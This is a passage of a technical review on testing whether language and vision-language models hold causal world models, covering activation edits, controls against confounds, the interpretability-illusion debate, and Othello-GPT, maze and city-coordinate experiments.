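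On a two-option question, an edit that only disrupts the model can also produce high agreement, because any changed answer must be the opposite one. Shifting the column codes by half the image's width doesn't mirror them, yet it flipped 78% to 84% of the answers that met the same condition. In a later analysis, Cui and colleagues rearranged the columns at random. The share of answers that flipped was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the rearrangement reversed the order of the two objects than when it kept their order, but 17% to 44% still flipped when the order was kept. Mirroring the codes also reduced the Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy at counting objects by 16 to 18 percentage points.

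A test with four options (left, right, on and under) gives better evidence about direction. In the three main models, mirroring the codes reversed 72% to 95% of the left-right answers. Random rearrangements in the Qwen models mostly reversed fewer than a third of the answers they changed, which is no better than chance. The half-width shift worked about as well as mirroring, so the effect isn't specific to mirroring. The results still suggest that left-right answers depend on a coherent set of column codes.

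These models seem to get left-right position mainly from the vision encoder, which fits Kang and colleagues' explanation of location IDs. A column code is already close to a left-right coordinate, so a model that uses it may be taking position from the input instead of computing it. Song and colleagues' text-only results are weaker than their image results, but they are therefore more relevant to whether a language model builds a configuration from a description.

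## Ruling out effects that do not come from a changed position

Even an edit effect of 1 doesn't show that the edit worked by changing a position. The added vector may have raised the score for "right" directly, or disrupted the model enough to change its answer. It may also have worked through a part of the network that the model doesn't normally use for the question.

### Output-word steering

If an edit adds a vector $v$ at the last token in the last layer, the margin changes by $(e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{left}}) \cdot v$, where $e_{\text{right}}$ and $e_{\text{left}}$ are the output weights for "right" and "left". If the edit is in an earlier layer, this product gives only the direct contribution, the part that skips all later computation.

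Suppose the direct contribution is 3.0 and the whole margin moved by 3.2. Then $3.0/3.2 \approx 94\%$ of the shift came from the edit's direct effect on the output, and the later layers added only 0.2. Even if the edit flipped every answer, we would learn almost nothing about positions from it. However, the 0.2 is a net figure, and could combine a gain of 1.5 by one route with a loss of 1.3 by another.

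The formula ignores the final normalisation, in which the model divides the last vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the size is 10 and the output weights give a margin of −20 before the division, so the final margin is −2. According to the formula, an edit that adds 30 before the division raises the final margin by 3, to +1. If the edit also increases the size to 12.5, the final margin is only $10/12.5 = 0.8$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) treats normalisation as nearly linear because the sizes vary little between ordinary inputs, but a very large edit can make this assumption invalid. To avoid the approximation, one can add $v$ to the final vector from the unedited run, apply the normalisation and calculate the margin.

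An edit at the word "cup" makes no direct contribution, but attention could still carry a signal for the word "right" to the last token. Kang and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. In their simplified derivation, the model's preference for "left" over "right" is the same product as above, with the location ID in place of $v$. They also found that activations for the word "left" were closer to the location IDs for the left side of the picture.

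One check is to remove the part of the vector that favours either word. With $d = e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{left}}$, the new vector is

$$v' = v - \frac{d \cdot v}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

If the edit still works with $v'$, a direct push towards "right" doesn't explain its effect. This check is only rough when the edit is made at "cup", because attention transforms what it copies from there. If the edit stops working, the result is ambiguous, because the model may encode being on the right in nearly the same direction as the word "right". In that case, the reversed question from the six-question table is more informative, because its expected answer is the opposite.

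### General disruption

Disturbing a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to space. A model that guesses between two possible answers will flip its answer half the time, so the 29.5% flip rate that Kang and colleagues found with noise is what we would see if the noise left the models guessing in 59% of cases.

Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit tests whether the edit's size alone explains its effect. This is a fairly weak control because a random vector is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the two typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The random vector may therefore barely change the activation along the directions that later layers use.

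For a stricter control, the experimenter shuffles the position labels across scenes, computes location IDs as before and scales them to the length of the real IDs. These vectors come from real differences between activations, so they are more likely to lie along directions the model uses. If they flip as many answers as the real IDs, the effect doesn't depend on position.

The experimenter can use a vector for the other spatial axis to test whether the effect is specific to left and right. A vector for "higher" should change answers about "above" and "below" but not answers about left and right. If it changes neither, it may just be too weak to affect the left-right answers. In models where the two axes overlap, the experimenter has to subtract the shared part first.

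An edit can damage the model in ways that don't show up in the margin, which is the log probability of "right" minus that of "left". Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.90 and "right" 0.06 before the edit, and 0.02 and 0.05 after it. The margin rises from about −2.7 to +0.9, as it could after a successful edit, but 93% of the probability is now on other words, so the model has mostly stopped answering the question. Reporting the total probability of the two answers would reveal this. Asking unrelated questions about the same scene, such as the colour of the cup, can also reveal damage.

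A control can also be hard to interpret if its effect is measured as a ratio. Kang and colleagues replaced activations with those from a recoloured copy of the picture, then divided the change in the answer's probability by the difference in that probability between the two unedited runs. Recolouring should hardly affect a left-right answer, so the denominator was probably close to zero. The ratios ranged from about −20 to 20, and they describe the result as mostly noise. The raw change in probability would have shown more clearly whether the swap had an effect.

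### How a dormant pathway can mimic a changed position

An edit can pass all of these controls and still work in a way that the unedited model doesn't. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when an experimenter replaces the part of an activation that lies along one direction. The replacement can change the answer only if the two inputs' activations differ along that direction and changes along it can affect the output. A single direction can have these two properties for unrelated reasons.

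Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three internal numbers are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is *dormant*. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

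Let the original input be 1 and the other input be 5, so the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the third number gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Now replace the part along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead:

1. The reading along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the original input and $5/\sqrt{2}$ for the other, a difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$. All of this difference comes from the disconnected number.
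2. The edit adds $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$, so the activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$.
3. The second number is now 2, which no input could produce. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The output is the same as before, although the number that normally carries the signal is still 1. If $x$ were the cup's position, we could wrongly conclude that the network reads the position along $v$.

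Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of them, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to". It has to finish the sentence with the other name, "Mary". To do this, it uses information about which name came first. The researchers looked for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that replacing the part of the activation along it produces a chosen output. They searched both the residual stream and a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The block computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on its output.

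The table shows how much each replacement reduced the margin for the correct name. Above 100%, the average margin favours the wrong name.

| What the edit replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The part along the DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, after removing the disconnected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and replacing everything in the block slightly helped the correct answer. The paper calls this an "interpretability illusion". The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, but its disconnected part is harder to define. The paper used the part that is not read by three attention heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism) known to matter for this task.

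### The reply, and what is still in dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the check also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third number, or $(0, 0, 1)$, carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that an edit along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check would count the true direction as an illusion.

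That result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues replace the part of the activation along the line through the remainder, which is equivalent to scaling the remainder to length 1 first. The activation then becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the true direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it removes the discrepancy. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ passes too, because only one direction affects the output when a network has a single output. The toy network therefore helps explain the illusion but can't show whether this check detects it.

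Wu and colleagues' broader objection, which doesn't depend on this calculation, is that a real network's activations will usually vary along some disconnected directions as well as connected ones. They see this as a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion. They add that the direction in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three such effects together could change the prediction.

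In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only learn to return one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates.

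Researchers still disagree about what to call an effect that the edit produces but the whole activation does not. The feed-forward block might contain two signals that normally cancel, and the edit might separate them. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, especially since they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. But they concede that rotating the toy network's internal numbers makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one, so their view relies on treating components such as feed-forward blocks as meaningful units.

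Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of replacing only the part of an activation along a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. Replacing the part can have the larger effect. Suppose rewriting the text changes an activation by $(1, 0)$, and the margin rises by 1 for every unit along either coordinate. Replacing the whole activation raises the margin by 1. Replacing only the part along $(0.924, 0.383)$ adds $(0.854, 0.354)$ and raises the margin by 1.21. The extra effect requires a change in the second coordinate, which rewriting the text does not change.

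DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it in fourteen models on tasks such as grammar and sentiment. At the last activation before the output, its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole activation, depending on the model. When they instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, the median difference was 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the usual training objective.

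By this measure, the direction in Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward block looks misleading, because its effect is 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole activation. But their "faithful" direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole activation. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so comparing effect sizes would not detect it.

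For the cup, the experimenter can patch in the whole activation from the rewritten description at the same token and layer. If this gives an edit effect of 0.2 and the spatial edit gives 0.6, the spatial edit has a larger effect than the activation the model itself produces there for the rewritten description. The comparison is only fair if the descriptions differ in little besides position, since a change in the order of mention could counteract the effect of the new position in the whole patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz also measure how much patching one token adds when another is patched too, in case the effect depends on both.

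The claim about world models is about what the unedited model does, so an effect that only the edit can produce doesn't support it. Location IDs should be less vulnerable to such effects than trained directions because they come from averages. In most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, differences of averages had 0.88 times the total effect of the whole activation. However, they tested replacements, not steering at several times the natural strength.

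### Activations that no text produces

Even a small edit along the correct axis can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose a model encodes a cup at position $p$ as $(p, p^2)$, so cups at 3 and 0 have the activations $(3, 9)$ and $(0, 0)$. Changing only the first number to move the cup from 3 to 0 gives $(0, 9)$, which no description produces. A linear probe on the first number would output the intended position, 0, but the later layers might respond unpredictably to the unnatural activation.

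*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested whether three common kinds of edit, including DAS and replacements along an average difference, make activations differ from natural ones. The researchers used the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. The edited activations were further from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other, even with edits that had produced the intended behaviour with high accuracy.

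That alone doesn't invalidate an edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe this line of work as distinguishing harmless divergence, along directions that don't affect behaviour, from "pernicious" divergence, which activates hidden pathways. A large distance is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a small distance doesn't rule out pernicious divergence. Replacing an activation along one direction never moves it further than replacing the whole activation would, yet it can still activate a hidden pathway.

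Activations can also be natural individually but not in combination. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the activations for two words of a film review into a run on the opposite review, Pythia-410m's answer moved about 20% further than it did when they changed the whole text. In a spatial test, an edit at "cup" likewise leaves the tokens for the book and lamp as they were in the old scene.

One proposed remedy, developed by Bao and colleagues (2026) and tested by Tanyel and Ayvaz, is to train a direction to match the model's full set of next-token probabilities on the other text, instead of making one answer as likely as possible. At the last activation, this brought the median effect to between 0.91 and 1.06 times that of replacing the whole activation. It worked less well inside the network. Among 4,630 combinations of layer and token where replacing the whole activation had no clear positive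 effect, directions trained this way still had a clear positive effect in 3,720, compared with 4,300 for ordinary DAS.

In any test that uses a rewritten description as its standard, an edit trained to match the predictions for that description can succeed at a token that the model doesn't normally use for the answer. The comparison with the whole activation is therefore still necessary.

### Mappings that are too flexible

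The edits so far have followed straight directions. A researcher could instead train a non-linear map that separates an activation into a list of object positions and the rest of its information. The researcher would then change one position and convert the result back into an activation. This method might detect curved encodings like $(p, p^2)$, but it can also make the test meaningless. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that matching a network to an algorithm is vacuous when the map has no limits, because a flexible enough map can align almost any network with almost any algorithm.

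Suppose a model answers 100 spatial questions by pattern matching, and its activation is different for each one. A flexible map can assign an arbitrary code to each activation. These codes can be arranged so that changing the entry for "cup" from "left" to "right", then converting the code back into an activation, produces the activation from another question that the model answers with "right". The edit then works every time because the map is a lookup table containing the answers, even though the model never represented where the cup was.

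A linear map can memorise much less of its training data than a more flexible map can. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, two spatial directions have 8,192 weights, however many scenes there are. Li and colleagues require researchers to specify the class of permitted maps in advance, which also prevents them from trying increasingly flexible maps until one works. Testing on new scenes and objects then reveals whether a map has only memorised its training examples.

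Even with these precautions, a linear map may learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues suggested this after noticing that even a linear map can produce the intended answers more often than the network does. In a spatial test, for example, an edited model might answer 90% of questions correctly when the unedited model gets only 76% right from the rewritten descriptions. The higher score would be a warning sign, because the edit is supposed to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

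Testing on new examples also can't reveal a push that works in every scene. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on sentences like the one about Mary and John with new templates, its effect still exceeded the whole activation's in all 13 cases. Questions with opposite expected answers are a better way to detect that kind of push. It is also useful to repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. That copy can't have learned to use positions, so an edit that works equally well there provides little evidence about the trained model.

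### When the edit does nothing

An edit may have no effect because the model doesn't use the encoded position, because the experimenter edited the wrong subspace, or because the edit missed other copies of the information. Makelov and colleagues also mention that normally inactive components may take over when an edit changes the original signal.

In experiments with GPT-2, Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction in each attention head of one layer to change the information about which name came first. No single head produced the intended answer. The two most important heads together produced it less than 20% of the time, while a direction in the combined output of the layer's attention produced it about 48% of the time. A null result from individual heads alone could have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that this layer's attention didn't matter.

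After a null result, the first check is whether the edit lasted. If a probe in a later layer reads the old position again, the model has probably restored it from another copy. If the probe still reads the new position, the experimenter can replace the whole activation at the same token with the one from the other text. If this changes the answer and the spatial edit didn't, the model uses information at that token that the edit missed. That information could be position encoded in a different subspace, or something else that differs between the two texts.

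If replacing the whole activation fails too, the experimenter can include more tokens. This must eventually work if the two descriptions have the same number of tokens and the question is the same, because replacing every token's activation in one layer gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from the rewritten description. Once this works, the experimenter can edit only the spatial subspace at the same tokens. If the answers still don't change, even though the probes decode the new position, that is fairly good evidence that the model isn't using this encoding to answer. Evidence from several subspaces would be more convincing, because the probes may be reading a copy of the position that the model doesn't use.

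If the average edit effect is 0.05 with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.4, the model may still make moderate use of the position. An interval from −0.02 to 0.04 would rule out all but a very small average effect. Even then, large effects in a few scenes could be diluted in the average, or effects in opposite directions could cancel.

Models do sometimes encode information without using it. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2026 study by Konrad and colleagues in which a linear probe could decode the moral framing of a text from a model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's moral verdicts. Similarly, a model could encode the cup's position but answer left-right questions from the wording. Even if a test on those questions gives a null result, the model might still use the position for something else, such as naming the leftmost object.

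## Board games and mazes, where every correct prediction can be computed

In a board game, the rules determine which moves are legal on any board, so a short program can list every correct next token after an experimenter edits the model's internal representation of the board. With a described scene, the experimenter usually has to compare the edited model's answers with the answers the model gives to a rewritten description, which may be wrong. Researchers can also generate millions of games and train a small model on nothing else, so they know exactly what it has learned from. This kind of test began with Othello-GPT, a model trained in this way.

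### One flipped disc

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a row starts with an empty square, followed by two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. The player can legally move to the empty square because that would trap both of the opponent's discs. If the disc next to the empty square were the player's, this row would no longer make the move legal, but if only the next disc along were changed, it still would. Flipping one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, while most stay as they were. An edit to the model that only made one move more likely could rarely reproduce this pattern of changes.

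In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token. The model received only the sequence of squares, without the rules, the colours or which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the rest made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

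They then trained a non-linear probe to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer it misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified 26%. To make the edit, they adjusted the activation at the last move in small steps until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They repeated this in every later layer, because those layers also read from earlier moves, which still encoded the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit in later layers.

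If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the score compares them with the model's $N$ most probable moves. It counts the illegal moves that the model included and the legal moves that it left out. Since both lists have $N$ entries, every illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so

$$\text{errors} = 2(N - k),$$

where $k$ is the number of legal moves among the model's top $N$. The unedited predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. Over 1,000 test cases, 0.12 corresponds to 60 misplaced moves in total, so the model predicted the full set of legal moves in at least 94% of cases. This is whole-scene scoring of the kind that a test with described objects needs.

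### Boards that no game can reach

In another 1,000 cases, the target was a board that no legal game can produce. For example, Black's first move always captures exactly one disc, so it leaves four black discs and one white one. Changing the colour of any one of these five gives an impossible board.

On unreachable boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06, so at least 97% of cases were entirely correct. A model that had memorised which moves follow which sequences would have no memorised answer for these boards, because no sequence leads to them. Using the nearest familiar board wouldn't work well either, because the original board differs from the target by a single disc and its predictions still contain an average of 2.59 errors when scored against the target.

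No sequence of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so the correct predictions for it can only be computed from the rules. But whether a move is legal depends on individual lines of discs, and every line on an unreachable board may be common in ordinary games. The result is therefore evidence that the model isn't relying on memorised sequences of moves, though it could still be relying on memorised lines.

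### Mine and yours

The first probe was non-linear, so it might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt with a linear probe in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The probe did poorly with the labels "black" and "white" but almost perfectly with "mine", "yours" and "empty", which Garg later used too.

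Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times t.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives the right sign in all four cases. A model can therefore encode $m$ and $t$ along separate directions without having a direction for "black".

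With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could replace the step-by-step adjustment with simple steering. They added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer and scored the predictions as before:

| Change to one square | Errors without an edit | Errors with the non-linear edit | Errors with the added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
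| Erase the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Erasing discs worked best, but flipping their colour provides better evidence of a world model. Outside the centre, a square is occupied if its token has appeared in the game, so a linear function of the input can recover which squares are occupied without using the network. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, that part of the board doesn't count as learned. A disc's colour, however, depends on the captures made since it was placed.

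Nanda and colleagues also found directions that encode which discs the latest move captured. When the target board returned one of these discs to its previous colour, subtracting that disc's direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing only "mine" and "yours" could therefore leave the model with a record of a capture that no longer fits the board.

Researchers still use the one-disc flip. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) applies it to variants of Othello and scores predictions by each variant's rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) applies it to models trained on more than one set of rules. Probe vectors from the classic game edited boards in a variant with comparable accuracy, although the two games' vectors were only moderately similar. Low cosine similarity between two probes is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different representations. *MetaOthello* also warns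 that editing every layer gives the strongest steering but may change more than necessary.

### Late layers and late games

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited a model's activations one layer at a time. They took a game with two possible next moves, ran the model on the game with the second move, and changed the activation to encode the board after the first move instead. Then they checked whether the model's scores for all next moves became similar to those it gave after the first move. They therefore judged the edit against the model's own predictions, much as tests that rewrite the description do.

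The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although a linear probe could decode the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the board state by that point. The result also makes it less likely that the successful edits worked by directly raising the scores of particular moves, since such edits should work at least as well near the output.

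A model with only one layer reportedly encodes the board but doesn't use it. This isn't very surprising, because the only step after that layer is the final scoring of the moves. The model still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, so a model can score fairly high without first computing a board and then using it.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on "surface statistics" late in the game, because few options remain. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that, from about move 30, the correct moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet when they edited 1,000 positions from this part of the game with their multi-layer method, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

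These results are compatible if the model has two ways of finding legal moves late in the game. One might use simple cues, such as whether a square is empty and what surrounds it, and the other might use the whole board. Overriding the simple cues may require editing several layers rather than one. Nanda and colleagues also consider that early layers might make a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board. In either case, the multi-layer edit shows that the encoded board *can* control late moves, but not how much it controls them in the unedited model.

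Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the activations to scratch paper on which several layers gradually write the board state while other layers already use it. They argue that one layer's activations may be enough to read a world model, but that controlling it may require editing activations at several layers.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained models to output the shortest path through a maze, one square at a time. The input listed the connections between neighbouring squares, separated by semicolons, and then the start and target squares. A program can compute the shortest path with or without a given connection, so the correct output after an edit is again known. The researchers studied their two best models, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of ordinary mazes.

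They found the connections with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoder's training uses no labels, so they had to work out afterwards which features indicated each connection. In Terry, a single feature indicated each connection. Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one active for connections in general. They think this is why earlier attempts to edit such models with a single probe direction failed.

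Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. Additions changed the path more reliably than removals. They interpret this as a sign that the model relies more on the presence of a connection than on its absence.

The editing method could also explain the asymmetry. After a removal, the text still names the two connected squares, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from those tokens. The list contains nothing that explicitly contradicts an added connection. Adding a connection is also a stronger edit, because it sets the feature to its maximum in many places, whereas removing one only returns the feature to the value it has when the connection is absent. Strength did matter, since additions that used one fixed value for every feature were mostly less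 effective.

The removals all failed in Stan for a different reason. Each removal starts from a text with one extra connection, which made the list longer than those in Stan's training data. Stan couldn't solve mazes with longer lists because it had learned a separate code for each position in the text, and these codes didn't extend to longer inputs. When the researchers kept the text at its usual length and added the extra connection through the activations instead, Stan's path reflected it in 35% of cases.

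In the maze, the edited model did better than the same model reading a rewritten description. Stan's known problem with long inputs is a better explanation for this than the edit solving the task itself, which the same result would give reason to suspect in a test with described objects. The computed path shows that the edited model's answer was correct. Stan could sometimes use a map with more connections than it could take in from text, though the edit still failed in most cases.

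### A board assembled from local rules

An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how Othello-GPT computes the board state and uses it to choose moves. This appears to be the work Mitchell describes. One neuron becomes active when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This update is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other neurons.

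The analysis also found local rules for choosing moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that can make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for a typical square. Neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while other moves barely changed. The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only a collection of independent rules.

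If they are right, we should expect the edits to work. One set of rules computes the board, and another detects lines on it. After an edit flips a disc, different lines match and the predicted moves change accordingly. This also works on unreachable boards, because a neuron that detects one line can respond the same way whatever the rest of the board looks like. A network could therefore make correct predictions from a board that researchers can decode and edit, without containing any general procedure for Othello.

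The word "heuristics" may be misleading for the second set of rules. A move is legal exactly when at least one of the 1,036 patterns is present, so a network that checked all of them would apply the rule of the game perfectly. Readers of the report made the related point that an ordinary program can check for legal moves with a few nested loops, but if it ran all the checks at the same time, they would look like many unrelated local tests.

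Another reader argued that computing the board with partial rules, which later layers correct, may be close to the best that Othello-GPT's design allows. The obvious algorithm updates the board once per move, for up to 60 moves, but the model has only eight layers. It can't start from the finished board for the previous move, because that board exists only in a late layer, which the early layers for the current move can't read.

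Rules that are nearly always right can still fail badly in unusual positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used move sequences designed to make models trained on chess games predict an illegal move. For most models, at least one way of choosing the sequences succeeded close to 100% of the time. An Othello edit test on ordinary games could miss similar failures, although these attacks were on chess models and changed the moves instead of the activations.

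An edit test can show that the later layers use the board, but it overwrites what the earlier layers produced, so it can't show whether they computed the board with many rules or one procedure. To find out, researchers have to test the earlier layers, for example by playing games in which the A4 rule gives the wrong answer and checking whether the model's mistakes are concentrated in those games. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues the search for individual rules, and still describes the model as first updating its board and then using it to predict moves. Researchers use an inductive-bias test for a separate question, whether a model draws on the board when it learns a new task.

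### Seven more models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They measured how often the models predicted legal moves, how similar activations were across models, and whether the models represented neighbouring squares in similar ways. They did not edit any activations.

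When trained on the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on the next move. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the results worse. On the full set of tournament games, for instance, GPT-2 had an error rate of 13.6% with pretraining and 5.6% without it.

Yuan and Søgaard compared pairs of models by fitting a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's. After this mapping, the average cosine similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes and edits. That seems doubtful, because a model predicts its next move from its final layer, so two models could match there just by making similar predictions. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models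 with that much training still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so their activations could be similar without encoding an accurate board.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, also tested a model without editing it. They used a model trained on games people had played to win and tested it on games made up of random legal moves. The model was more likely to predict a legal move when its attention clearly reflected which earlier moves had made later ones possible. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the model used that structure to choose its moves.

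### From one game to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is good evidence that next-token training can produce a world model that controls predictions, but a general language model may not have one for scenes described in text. Every token in Othello-GPT's training data was a move, and the legal moves always depended on the board, so tracking the board helped with almost every prediction. In ordinary text, few words depend on whether a cup is to the left of a plate, and a model can often predict those from the wording alone.

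An Othello board always has the same 64 squares, each in one of three states, and the moves determine the state of every square, whereas a story can introduce any object, leave its position vague or change the viewpoint. Researchers knew what to look for in Othello but still began with the wrong labels for the discs. For a scene described in a story, they have to guess whether the model encodes coordinates, relations between pairs of objects or something else.

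Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters for a single game, which is enough to store a separate rule for every line on the board. The heuristics report warns that the model may not be typical of language models because it is so large relative to its task. A general-purpose language model can't store a rule for every arrangement of every set of objects, which could force it to learn a more general way of representing space or could leave it with cruder shortcuts.

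Edits to models that read ordinary text have had weaker effects so far. Song and colleagues' swaps of location IDs in text-only models often failed to change a model's answer to a single question, while the Othello edits nearly always produced the whole set of legal moves. The models and measures are too different for a direct comparison, but the Othello results are clearly no guide to what to expect from models trained on text. As an intermediate step, Li, Hopkins and colleagues proposed in 2022 to look for a representation of the board in language models whose training text happens to include game transcripts. Such a model would have learned the game as a tiny part of what it has to predict.

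## Judging the published test on Llama 3.2

Before Tehenan and colleagues edited spatial relations in Llama 3.2, Gurnee and Tegmark had looked for maps of real places in Llama 2. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the model and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the probe predicted the coordinates of new places with an $R^2$ of 0.91. When they left a whole country out of the probe's training data, the probe still tended to place it correctly relative to other countries, but at the wrong coordinates.

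Gurnee and Tegmark "conjecture, but do not show" that the model uses such a map for prediction. They changed a few individual neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model. Fixing the value of a neuron that tracked release dates changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting a location-tracking neuron to zero cut the probability of the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna to about a seventh of its original value. That sentence isn't typical, because it comes from a list of the ten contexts where the loss rose most. None of these experiments moved a place to new coordinates.

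The decoding result seems solid. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found a linear world map in models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, but it didn't edit the map either.

### Moving cities in GPT-Neo

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) set out to supply the missing intervention. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from the activations of two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then edited a city's location by changing its activation in small steps that moved the probe's prediction closer to chosen coordinates.

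Their most striking edit moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires. They had trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. After the edit, the classifier gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea, but the changes were too small to alter its answer. GPT-Neo itself never had to name a country in this test.

For next-word prediction, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the name of a city and its region, followed by "is located in the country of". They edited the activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12, either towards the city's true coordinates or away from them:

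| Measure | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.18 percentage points | about −50 points |
| Correct country in the top five words | +0.35 points | about −70 points |
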